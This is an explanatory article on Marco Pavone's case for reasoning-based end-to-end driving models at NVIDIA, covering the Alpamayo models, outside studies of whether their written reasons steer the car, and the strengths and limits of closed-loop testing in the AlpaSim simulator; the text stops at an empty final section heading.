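# Marco Pavone on autonomous vehicle safety and end-to-end driving

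## Who Marco Pavone is and how his view of self-driving has developed

Marco Pavone is an Italian engineer who works on autonomous systems, machines such as self-driving cars and spacecraft that sense their surroundings and act without a human operator. He is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University and leads autonomous vehicle research at the American chip company NVIDIA. In talks and articles, he argues that large learned models can help cars handle situations they have rarely or never encountered, and that showing such cars are safe requires new kinds of evidence.

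Pavone studied at the University of Catania in Sicily and then completed a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2010. In an interview with the newspaper Corriere della Sera, reported by 9colonne, he credited his adviser at MIT, Emilio Frazzoli, with teaching him "what research really means". He then joined NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds robotic spacecraft, as a research technologist in robotics. In 2012, at 32, he became a professor at Stanford, where he founded the Autonomous Systems Laboratory, which he still directs. According to AI4I, an Italian institute for industrial AI whose scientific committee he chairs, he has worked throughout his career on designing systems that operate reliably in uncertain and partly unknown surroundings.

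An older biography on NVIDIA's blog, *Marco Pavone*, lists him as director of autonomous vehicle research, on partial leave from Stanford. He was a senior director by June 2025. In November 2026, a newer NVIDIA author page, also titled *Marco Pavone*, gave his title as vice president of autonomous systems and physical AI research. "Physical AI" is the current term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world. His NVIDIA group concentrates on cars but has also begun to work on trucks, drones and humanoid robots, according to its home page, *Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research (ASPIRE) Group*.

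NVIDIA sells what Pavone recommends. His October 2025 post for the company's blog, *How AI Is Unlocking Level 4 Autonomous Driving*, lists its computers for training models in data centres, its software for simulating roads and traffic, and its computers that go in the car. If the car industry moves to large learned models, it will probably buy more of all three. NVIDIA expects a big market, and its *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* cites a projection of $400 billion for robotaxis by 2035. Pavone has an insider's knowledge of the technology, but results from outside the company should count for more than his word on how well it works.

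### How a driving system works and how engineers test it

Suppose a car is driving down a residential street at 30 km/h. A ball rolls out from behind a delivery van stopped at the kerb 25 metres ahead.

In a modular stack, where the driving software is built from separate parts, the perception part turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a stationary van and a small round object moving left at two metres per second. The prediction part extends each motion over the next few seconds and finds that the round object, a ball, will have crossed the lane before the car gets there. The planning part looks for a path that stays clear of all the predicted positions, and the control part turns that path into steering and braking. With only this information, the planner can reasonably keep the car going, but a human driver would brake because a child may be running after the ball. The camera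 may even have caught a sign of the child, such as a shadow under the van, but if the list has no entry for shadows, the planner never receives it. This is what Pavone means when he writes, in the same post, that separate modules lose information at each handoff.

An end-to-end model is one learned model that turns sensor input into a planned path for the car. It doesn't have to reduce the scene to a list first, so the shadow can in principle affect the path, but whether the car brakes depends on what the model has learned. After a crash with a modular stack, engineers can check whether perception missed the child or prediction misjudged where the child was going. That is harder with an end-to-end model, which gives them no list to inspect unless its designers make it produce one.

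Balls and children are common enough to appear in training data, but a mattress in the road, one of Pavone's examples, is rarer. Engineers use the term long tail for the many situations that are each rare but together cause much of the remaining risk. Some invented numbers show why the long tail is hard to deal with. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each happens once in 100 million kilometres, a car will encounter one every 10,000 kilometres on average, which for many drivers is less than a year. Yet a company must expect to drive 100 million kilometres to record any given kind once, and one recording is not much to learn from.

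How much the long tail matters depends on whether the driver or the car has to handle it. The industry still uses the levels of driving automation that the Society of Automotive Engineers set out in 2014. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over on request. Level 4 needs no human fallback within a defined area and set of conditions, and Level 5 removes the restriction to an area. Most commercial robotaxis run at Level 4, according to NVIDIA's *What Is Autonomous Vehicle?*. If there is a mattress in the road, the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to handle it, while a Level 4 car has to handle it alone or at least come to a safe stop.

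Engineers can test a driving model in two ways, and the results may differ a great deal. Open-loop testing compares the model's output with recorded driving. The model receives video from a real trip, proposes a path at each moment, and is scored on how close that path comes to the one the human driver took. Its proposals do not affect the video. In closed-loop testing, the model's steering moves the car, usually a simulated one, and the next image shows the street from the car's new position. If a model steers ten centimetres too far to the left at every step, the recording in the open-loop test puts it back in the middle of the lane each time, so the error never exceeds ten centimetres and the score looks good. In the closed-loop test, the car is a metre off after ten steps, perhaps in the oncoming lane, and the model must now steer from a view that is rare in recordings of careful human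 drivers. Other road users can also react to the car, which is impossible in a recording.

### His forecasts from 2019 to 2026

In *The self-driving car, a challenge for algorithms. Interview with Marco Pavone*, published by Aspen Institute Italia in December 2019, Pavone said that the first self-driving vehicles could become available on a large scale in a few years, but that the technology would need "at least a decade" to become pervasive. The editor's introduction also mentions ten years, but as a pessimistic guess for when the cars would reach ordinary roads, which it predicts is still a few years away.

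He called himself quite optimistic but said machines were "still very short on intelligence", by which he meant the ability to behave sensibly in unknown situations. An examiner can assess a human driver in a few minutes, he said, but a self-driving car needs millions of kilometres of experience. Developers would also have to test the cars in every city where they would operate. He saw no consensus on when a self-driving car is safe, and he left open whether a lower accident rate than that of human drivers would be enough.

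By October 2024 he sounded more confident. "Autonomous systems are now becoming a reality", he told the host Russ Altman in Stanford Engineering's podcast *The future of autonomous vehicles*, pointing to the robotaxis already working in some American cities. He placed the field's low point in 2018 and 2019, when the technology proved very hard to turn into a product and a number of companies shut down. His optimism in the Aspen interview therefore dates from the slump. The recovery he described differed somewhat from his forecast, because many companies had moved from full self-driving to driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which was useful and made money. The trend was upward, he said, but with a scope "a bit different" from the one he and Altman had discussed seven years before.

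His explanation of the gap between people and machines had also changed. In 2019 he saw how quickly people learn as a sign of how far machines had to go, and he described the gap as a general weakness of machines. In 2024 it looked to him like a shortage of the right training data. He said that people learn to drive in a few hours because they bring a lifetime of other experience to it, and that engineers could now give a car something similar with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

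After that his public statements became steadily bolder. Everyday AI, a technology podcast, promised in the notes for his March 2025 episode, *Autonomous Driving* (2025), that autonomous vehicles would become a reality that year, but this was the show's advertising, not Pavone's claim. In Turin that June, he said that fully autonomous cars were developing as a new form of public transport, such as the driverless taxis in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (De Biase, *Humanoid robots are the new frontier for Italian industry*). In his blog post of October 2025 he wrote that autonomous driving had made more progress in the past three to four years than in the previous decade combined. He gave no measure of progress, so readers can't check the comparison. In May 2026 he told the newspaper la Repubblica that even people in the field would have struggled to imagine the current level of the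 technology two or three years earlier. AI4I quotes the remark, which covers robots as well as cars. On 4 June 2026 he gave a talk in Denver titled "The ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving", listed in NVIDIA's *Reinventing Autonomy With Reasoning AI* (2026).

Driverless services have grown considerably. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added almost 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The best figures come from California, where companies must report to the state regulator. Hubbard counted about 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or roughly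 357,000 a week, about 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

The same data show signs that the service is still maturing. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. In the third quarter, its remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per hundred rides, and 47.9% of the miles were driven without a passenger. The company reported 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, so that rate cannot be compared directly with human crash statistics, which usually leave out minor crashes.

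Europe is further behind. In August 2026, Waymo was only preparing to map streets in Germany and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). This is much like the city-by-city work Pavone had expected in 2019. Potter notes in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that NVIDIA's partners in Europe, including Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Volkswagen's van division, had plans and test vehicles in October, but none was running a full commercial service on public roads.

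Seven years on, the first half of Pavone's 2019 forecast looks roughly right for American cities, if "large scale" can mean taxi fleets and "a few years" can mean five or more. He defined neither phrase, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. The second half has held so far, since self-driving cars are not pervasive, but a forecast of "at least a decade" could have failed only if they had spread faster than he expected. He deserves some credit for not promising more, at a time when an editor could read the same interview as a forecast of self-driving cars within ten years at most. Most of the driverless rides in these cities are Waymo's, in cars that run its own software. They support his view that driverless cars were coming, but they are little evidence of whether the kind of system he now recommends is the best way to build them.

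### The three-part programme

Pavone has used nearly the same abstract to describe that system and the research behind it on several occasions. These include a talk at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, in spring 2024; New York University's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* on 3 April 2025; and AI4I's *Ensuring Physical AI safety in AI-enabled autonomous systems* in Turin on 30 June 2025, where he shared the programme with Riccardo Mariani, NVIDIA's vice president for safety. The abstract starts from the idea that foundation models, and the lessons engineers learned in building them, can change how companies develop self-driving cars, both in the vehicle and in the data centre, and three lines of research follow.

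He puts simulation first and wants it to be "universal and controllable". An end-to-end model takes in raw sensor data, so it can't use a simulator that only moves boxes around on a map. The simulator has to produce the images the cameras would record and plausible traffic behavior. Engineers must also be able to control what happens in it, or they will wait as long for a rare event as they would on the road.

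The driving software comes next and is meant to use foundation models to "generalize to long-tail events". This is his answer to the problem he described in 2019. If a company cannot record every unusual event, the car has to rely on knowledge from other sources.

The last part is "ensuring safety with foundation models in the loop", meaning when such a model takes part in the car's driving decisions. It is the hardest to settle because the other two parts make it harder. A model that draws on general knowledge to handle an unfamiliar scene is, by design, working outside the cases anyone has tested, and a simulated test is only as useful as the simulator is realistic. Working through a list of situations cannot give engineers safety assurance for a car of this kind, which is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

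By 2026 Pavone's emphasis had moved to models that reason step by step about a scene. They were the focus of *Reasoning Models for Physical AI*, his lecture for a summer school on computer vision, which used NVIDIA's Alpamayo family of open driving models as the main example. He still counted safety and real-world deployment among the open challenges. His group at NVIDIA continues all three lines and has added another, in which AI agents take over parts of the development work, such as labelling data, training models and testing them. His most recent post, which he wrote with his colleague Boris Ivanovic, is NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (10 November 2026). It is about making reasoning models small and fast enough for the computer in a car.

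## Why he favours end-to-end models that reason

Pavone's case for reasoning models starts with the limits of imitation. Most end-to-end models learn from recorded driving to reproduce the path the human driver took. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) makes the case in most detail, and its list of contributors credits Pavone with conceiving and guiding the project. The paper acknowledges that larger models and more data have improved imitation, but it describes models trained this way as brittle in rare and dangerous situations, where they have few examples to copy.

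One of its experiments shows diminishing returns from data. The team trained a small version of the model on increasing amounts of video, keeping the number of training steps fixed. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 clips reduced the error in the predicted path from 1.02 to 0.88 metres, but going to 2 million reduced it only to 0.87. These figures fit the claim, though the fixed amount of training may explain some of the flattening, and average error is a poor guide to rare events.

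In the seminar slides *Revolutionizing AV Development with Foundation Models*, Pavone's NVIDIA colleague Boris Ivanovic (2024) said that humans cope with the long tail by understanding the context and reasoning about it. A fleet of cars can record many lifetimes of driving, but this still leaves gaps, which he wanted to fill with general experience. One slide shows a language model's advice for a road with horses on it: slow down, keep right and pass carefully so as not to startle them. A model can learn how horses react from almost any text about horses. Pavone gave a similar reason on Stanford Engineering's podcast later that year, when he compared foundation models with a learner driver's experience. He said the internet may hold something "close enough" to an event that a car would never meet on its training drives, even if that material has nothing to do with driving.

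The Alpamayo-R1 paper concludes that a driving model should build on broad pretraining and reason before it acts. It takes the idea of reasoning first from language models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which often give better answers when they write out intermediate steps. The language model is the core of Alpamayo-R1, whereas in Ivanovic's slides it was still an optional addition that could run occasionally alongside a faster driving network.

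This argument doesn't require the reasoning to be in words. A person who brakes for a ball probably doesn't form a sentence. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes in an internal numerical code. The model ran faster and produced better paths than both a model that reasoned in text and one that didn't reason. These results support reasoning before acting, but suggest that text may not be the best medium for it. However, reasoning in numerical code doesn't give people an explanation they can read, which the Alpamayo-R1 paper lists among the main benefits of reasoning.

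### How Alpamayo-R1 works

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It takes in images and text and produces actions, in this case a path for the car. In the paper's experiments, it receives two seconds of video from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's recent motion. These go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. Cosmos-Reason writes a short explanation, for instance that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network, the decoder, then uses the images, the motion record and the explanation to plan the car's path for the next six seconds.

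The decoder uses a diffusion method, which turns random noise into a path step by step. It represents the path as a sequence *a* of accelerations and curvatures, ten per second. In training, it sees the human driver's sequence mixed with noise *ε*:

*a_t* = *t·a* + (1 − *t*)·*ε*, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The model learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to what the human did. On the road, it starts from pure noise, takes about five steps in the predicted direction and converts the result into positions. Different noise can lead to different sensible paths, such as passing an obstacle on either side, whereas a model that averaged them would aim for the middle. The method takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with 222 for writing out the path one number at a time.

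The model learned to explain its driving from NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset, which contains 700,000 video segments with written reasons. Explanations in earlier datasets often consisted of advice to be careful, mentions of the sunny weather, or causes that happened only later in the clip. To avoid these problems, NVIDIA picks a moment about half a second before the driver changes behaviour. An annotator watches the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever could matter to the decision. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and chooses what the driver did from a list of 15 decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes. The explanation may use only causes that the annotator listed before seeing the outcome.

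People label only roughly 10% of the data. To label the rest, the team gave models such as GPT-5 the video, the car's motion and similar instructions. GPT-5 also graded a sample of the resulting explanations, which scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. Its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time, but it was still grading the work of models like itself. Better grading also can't remove the guesswork from the labels, because neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had access to the driver's actual reasons. A model trained on these labels learns to imitate an observer's best guesses.

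Imitating explanations doesn't ensure that the car does what the text says. The team therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers for the same scene and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A large reasoning model scores each explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference. A set of rules translates the path into simple manoeuvres and awards 1 point if they match the text in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A further score penalises distance from the human's path, collisions and jerky movement. The paper reports what happened in a 500-million-parameter model as the team added these rewards:

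| Training | Average path error | Reasoning score (0–5) | Agreement of text and path (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the team rewarded only the explanations, the explanations got much better, but the path error rose slightly and the path matched the text less often. A model can evidently learn to write better reasons without following them when it drives. When the team rewarded agreement between the text and the path, agreement rose, as expected, but path error also fell to 1.92 metres, even though the team had not yet rewarded accurate paths. This is the paper's best sign that tying the text to the action improves the driving.

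### What the tests found

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, compares Alpamayo-R1 with a baseline that the team trained on the same clips without explanations. In the open-loop test, each model proposes six paths, and the score counts only the one closest to the human's. With route information, the error on ordinary clips fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, or 4.8%. On a set of difficult clips it fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, which the paper gives as 12%. Pavone's argument predicts this larger gain on difficult clips. However, a model that named only the manoeuvre, without reasons, reached 0.928 metres on the difficult set, so about half of the benefit there may come from committing to a manoeuvre before drawing the path.

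The closed-loop test used 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator. The car left the road in 17% of scenes with the baseline model and 11% with Alpamayo-R1, the reasoning model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, reported in the abstract as a 25% reduction. That is a difference of about one scene, well within the paper's margins of error. For close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance between incidents hardly changed (0.86 km for the baseline, 0.87 km for Alpamayo-R1). The test does support the conclusion that the reasoning model stays on the road better.

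NVIDIA also drove a test car with the model on city streets. The paper reports that the car needed no human intervention, but doesn't give the distance or the number of trips. Each decision took 99 milliseconds on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. Writing the explanation took 70 of those milliseconds, and the baseline needed only 29 milliseconds in total.

### The Alpamayo 2 models

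NVIDIA released the model as Alpamayo 1 and followed it with Alpamayo 1.5. Both have 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Alpamayo 2 Super is three times as large and uses cameras all around the car. NVIDIA ranks it first of almost 40 models on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, 15.1 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.2 ahead of GPT-4o. NVIDIA ran this comparison itself, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024. NVIDIA intends developers to run Alpamayo 2 Super in a data centre, where it can label their recordings and help train smaller models that go in the car.

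Alpamayo 2 Edge, the in-car model that Pavone and Ivanovic presented in November 2026, has 2 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning only when needed. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from image to path on DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for cars, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. The model is slower than the 100 milliseconds that the Alpamayo-R1 paper gave as the typical requirement for real-time driving.

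Reasoning only when needed resembles the combination of fast and slow thinking in Ivanovic's slides, and it saves computing on routine roads. But it is also a problem for the long-tail argument, because the model has to identify a scene as unusual before reasoning about it. If it treats a ball rolling out from behind a van as routine, it may never infer that a child could follow.

### A small model that scored higher without reasoning

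In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI published a driving model that scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim without generating written reasons. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the model has 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Alpamayo's 10 billion. KE:SAI trained it in less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, using about 1,800 hours of public driving data, whereas NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of its own data for Alpamayo.

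KE:SAI attributes much of this to a training method that prevents shortcuts. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model can imitate it well by keeping its current speed, but such a model brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A model can also steer towards the points that mark the route while ignoring the road. KE:SAI therefore trained the network to interpret the images before giving it the car's speed. It added the route points last, and then only to a quarter of the examples.

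The result shows that a model can do well in AlpaSim without billions of parameters or written reasoning. It is consistent with NVIDIA's finding that explanations helped its own model, because the two companies' models differ in data, design and training as well as in reasoning. But it suggests that the gain from reasoning is small compared with what a better training method can achieve.

The test is weaker evidence about the long tail of rare events. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes and 1,650 hours from a public NVIDIA dataset, so the test resembled its training data fairly closely. Pavone wants models to use general knowledge to handle events that resemble nothing in their training data, and a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives probably contains few of those. A fair test would put both models in such situations.

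General knowledge also doesn't help if the model loses it while learning to drive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on what causes a car's behaviour in a scene and what would change it. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with the same language backbone as Alpamayo 1.5, answered 70.6% correctly. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. The below-chance score suggests that the answer format was part of the problem, since the researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong. Still, the 34-point gap is a reason for caution about an argument that relies on what the model knew before it learned to drive.

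### Whether the written reasons steer the car

NVIDIA presents the written reasons as insight into how the model decides, but they provide that insight only if they contribute to the decision. The model could instead compute a path from the images and generate a plausible reason alongside it.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), Pavone and his co-authors call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. For example, if a model says it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the way, and that is the real reason, it should drive straight on when the tree is gone. They also compared Alpamayo on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning, with an annotator judging the explanations. The path often improved even where the explanation had stayed the same or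 got worse.

A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They kept the images the same and had a language model rewrite the decision in the text, for example from nudging left to nudging right. In Alpamayo 1.5, this moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, beyond the effect of a harmless rewording. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so changing the decision had about 19% as much effect.

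They also checked whether the model's unedited text matched its path. When Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. This may overstate the mismatch, because a nudge is a small, temporary shift, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right will end up to the right. But AutoVLA, a rival model, matched in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset, so the measure must have some value.

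Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber's self-driving lab. On an empty simulated road, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with a warning about a car. After 5.9 seconds, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than it otherwise would have. The simulated images were unlike those in Alpamayo's training, and a model that can't interpret images well probably relies more on the text, so the researchers treat the size of the effect as an upper bound. They also found that an effect need not depend on the text's meaning. ORION, another driving model, slowed down more when given the word "depicts" repeated over and over than when given a coherent text.

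The two studies together suggest that the text probably influences Alpamayo 1.5, but much less than the images do. Chembu and colleagues found no influence when they swapped its reasoning, but they tested only one scene. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened this influence, since Nguyen and colleagues measured effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1, whose released version had no such training, according to Manalu and colleagues. A fifth of the effect of blinding the car is not negligible for a single sentence, but it is too little for an engineer investigating a crash to take the sentence as the reason for it.

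NVIDIA checks the reasoning with AlpaJudge, its own model for scoring written explanations, which it has calibrated against human judgments. One variant compares the explanation with a reference, and the other works without one. While developing Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA used AlpaJudge to evaluate explanations, choose training examples and supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Such scoring can catch explanations that mention an absent pedestrian or miss an obvious one. Using the scores as rewards requires care, because Alpamayo-R1's text and path became less consistent with each other when the team rewarded only the quality of the reasoning.

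Foutter and colleagues show that scoring a finished explanation cannot establish that it caused the action. They check five links, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated decision, and an explanation passes only if every link holds. With a perfect judge, a faithful model always passes, but a model that picks its path straight from the images and then writes a coherent explanation to match can also pass. The check is still useful in practice. When they used a learned version of it as a reward, the model responded 1.6 times as strongly to artificially altered scenes as a leading model did. AlpaJudge can likewise help developers get explanations that a careful human reader would accept. Developers still have to change the text or the scene and watch what the car does to find out whether it acted for the stated reason.

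## Testing driving systems in simulation

At a panel in Washington in October 2024, Pavone said that simulation lets engineers test very dangerous conditions "in a repeatable and varied way" and at scale, according to NVIDIA's account. For example, engineers can simulate a child chasing a ball into a car's path to see whether the car brakes, a test that would be too dangerous with a real child. They can run the scene a thousand times, change the light or move a nearby van, and repeat everything after the next software update.

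On Stanford Engineering's podcast, Pavone said that AI was "finally making simulation integral" to the development of autonomous systems. He also said that his team had created dangerous scenarios for simulation by feeding American crash reports into a large language model, which used them as starting points. A scenario may differ from the original crash, but basing it on a real event keeps it from being "arbitrarily crazy". According to Washabaugh's announcement in *Into the Omniverse*, Pavone's June 2025 episode of NVIDIA's AI Podcast was about how realistic simulation and digital twins, detailed virtual copies of real places, improve testing and reduce risks on the road.

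### Why road miles are slow evidence

In the Stanford interview, Pavone said that engineers usually treat safety as a requirement to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. They set a limit on how often a system may fail, based on how severe the failure would be and how often the situation comes up. They must then show, typically with statistics, that the system stays within the limit. Showing this for deaths takes a very long time with road driving alone.

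Suppose that human drivers cause 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to recent American figures, and that each death is a separate crash. If a self-driving car has *r* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*rn*). With 95% confidence, engineers can rule out any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore

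*r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To bring 3/*n* down to the human rate, a company must drive about 270 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 430 million. A test fleet of 100 cars that each cover 100,000 miles a year would take 27 years to drive 270 million miles. Waymo's collision figures imply that its California fleet drove roughly 33 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would take about two years.

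This illustration is not Pavone's own calculation. However, *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, makes the general point that collecting enough road tests for a confident estimate is often infeasible, citing a 2016 analysis by Kalra and Paddock.

Road miles also test only one version of the software. After an update, they count as evidence for the new version only to the extent that engineers can show it drives like the old one. NVIDIA went from Alpamayo 1 to Alpamayo 2 in less than a year. A simulator can rerun every old test on the new version overnight.

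### One closed-loop test, step by step

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open simulator, uses separate programs for the driving model, images, traffic, car controls and physics, and a central program to coordinate them. NVIDIA released it with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, all rebuilt from real drives.

The software rebuilds a scene by fitting a three-dimensional model to recordings from several cameras. In this technique, known as 3D Gaussian splatting, the model consists of many small translucent blobs. The simulator can then compute what a camera would have recorded from slightly to the left of its actual position.

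The scene then needs other road users. The simplest option is to replay the recorded cars and pedestrians exactly as they moved. The alternative is a traffic model that has learned from data how people drive. *BITS* (Xu, Chen and Ivanovic, 2022) describes one built at NVIDIA that works on two levels. The upper level infers what a driver might intend to do, such as turn left or continue straight, and the lower level imitates how human drivers carry out that intention. Choosing different intentions gives varied traffic from the same starting point, while the imitation keeps each movement plausible. The team tested the model on two large driving datasets for realism, variety and stability over longer runs.

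Once the scene is ready, the driving model receives camera images, the car's motion and the route, and returns a path. The control program turns the path into steering and braking, the physics program moves the car, and the loop starts again. In the public contest described in NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the loop runs ten times a second on the track that uses NVIDIA's driving data.

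Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, who came third on that track, give its scoring rule. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from the route. Otherwise the score is

min(*p*/0.8, 1),

where *p* is the distance covered as a share of what the human driver covered. A car that gets 60% as far as the human without an incident scores 0.75, and one that gets 80% as far already has full marks.

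### Closed-loop training in AlpaGym

Simulated drives can also be used to train driving models. NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, whose credits list Pavone among the senior managers, connects AlpaSim to a reinforcement learning system. The Alpamayo-R1 team had used reinforcement learning to score single answers to recorded scenes. AlpaGym scores whole simulated drives, so the model also learns from the results of its own steering.

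The outcome depends on the reward. NVIDIA's tutorial suggests starting with a simple one that adds the car's progress, subtracts 10 for a collision and 5 for leaving the road, and subtracts a little for distance from the human driver's path. If progress runs from 0 to 1, a clean drive scores about 1 and a parked car scores 0. A model that crashes in one scene out of 20 and completes the rest averages about 0.5, so it still scores higher than the parked car. Developers have to decide how much risk a given amount of progress is worth, and the model learns that trade-off from the weights they set in the reward.

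In November 2026, Pavone and Ivanovic reported that closed-loop training in AlpaGym had improved the driving of Alpamayo 2 Edge by 48.9%. Their post for NVIDIA compares the model with its best version without that training, a sensible baseline for judging whether the training helped. The introduction gives the gain in "closed-loop driving performance" without naming the metric or the test scenes. A 48.9% increase in the distance between incidents would mean about a third fewer incidents per kilometre, but if the metric combines safety with progress, much of the gain could come from driving faster.

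The figure also doesn't establish that the model would improve outside AlpaSim. AlpaGym trains models in AlpaSim, and NVIDIA's tutorial recommends testing them afterwards on AlpaSim scenes not used in training. Testing on new scenes can show that a model hasn't memorised particular streets. But these scenes have the same kind of images, traffic and scoring as the training scenes, so a model that has adapted to the simulator's quirks would do well on them too.

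*RoaD* (2025), another method Pavone co-developed, guides the model's simulated drives towards the human driver's path, then trains the model to imitate those drives. The paper reports a 41% better driving score and 54% fewer collisions, again in simulation.

Gao and colleagues provide evidence from outside NVIDIA. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. As shipped, it scored 0.377 on 433 AlpaSim scenes. Training on recorded drives raised the score to 0.766, and five rounds of closed-loop training raised it further to 0.907. In those rounds, a program with access to the map showed the model how to get back on course from places where it had drifted. The number of scenes scoring zero fell from 91 to 35 over the five rounds, mostly because the car stayed on the road and its route more often,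 but front collisions stayed at about 15. The team had given the model no examples of when to slow down, so the result doesn't show whether closed-loop training can teach a car to brake.

### Errors in the images and in the traffic

Simulated images are most reliable near the path the real camera took. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares AlpaSim's standard renderer, NuRec, with OmniDreams, a model that generates the video instead of reconstructing the scene. The team rendered drives from AlpaSim both ways and measured how closely the results resembled real footage. The two were similar near the recorded path. Farther away, NuRec's images deteriorated quickly, while those from OmniDreams deteriorated much less but required more computation.

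In that paper's closed-loop tests, collisions and road departures count only while the car is within 4 metres of the human's path. This keeps the worst images out of the results, but a traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so a car that swerves into the next lane to avoid a mattress is already close to the limit. Such manoeuvres are among the main reasons to use a simulator.

The team also ran four driving models through 501 scenes with each renderer and got the same ranking by total incidents. The paper overstates this result by calling it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world. Three of the four models were Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, two cameras and one camera, and almost any usable renderer should rank them in that order. The experiment also included no road driving by these models.

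Replayed traffic causes a different problem, because the other drivers can't react. If the model brakes for the ball earlier than the human did, the car behind carries on as recorded and runs into it. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes another entry in the challenge, which caused a collision in 35 of 150 scenes without emergency braking. With emergency braking, the car was hit from behind in 11 of those 35 scenes, still caused a collision in 9, earned full marks in 9, and failed in other ways in 6. On a real road, some of the 11 following drivers would have braked in time, but a replay can't show how many.

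*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that AlpaSim doesn't penalize a car for being hit from behind. That is fair if the car braked for a child, but the same rule applies if it stopped hard for no reason. The choice of rule can change a score greatly. When *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, Alpamayo had a close-encounter rate of 37%, or 11% counting only encounters that were its own fault. Its overall score was 0.23 when all close encounters counted and 0.45 when only at-fault ones did.

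Simulated traffic that reacts to the driving model should reduce this problem. NVIDIA has released a learned traffic model for AlpaGym, according to *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, but the challenge track in which Gao and colleagues competed still used replayed traffic. Learned traffic also introduces its own errors. If the simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones, an aggressive driving model will look safer than it is.

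### Scenes that nobody thought to include

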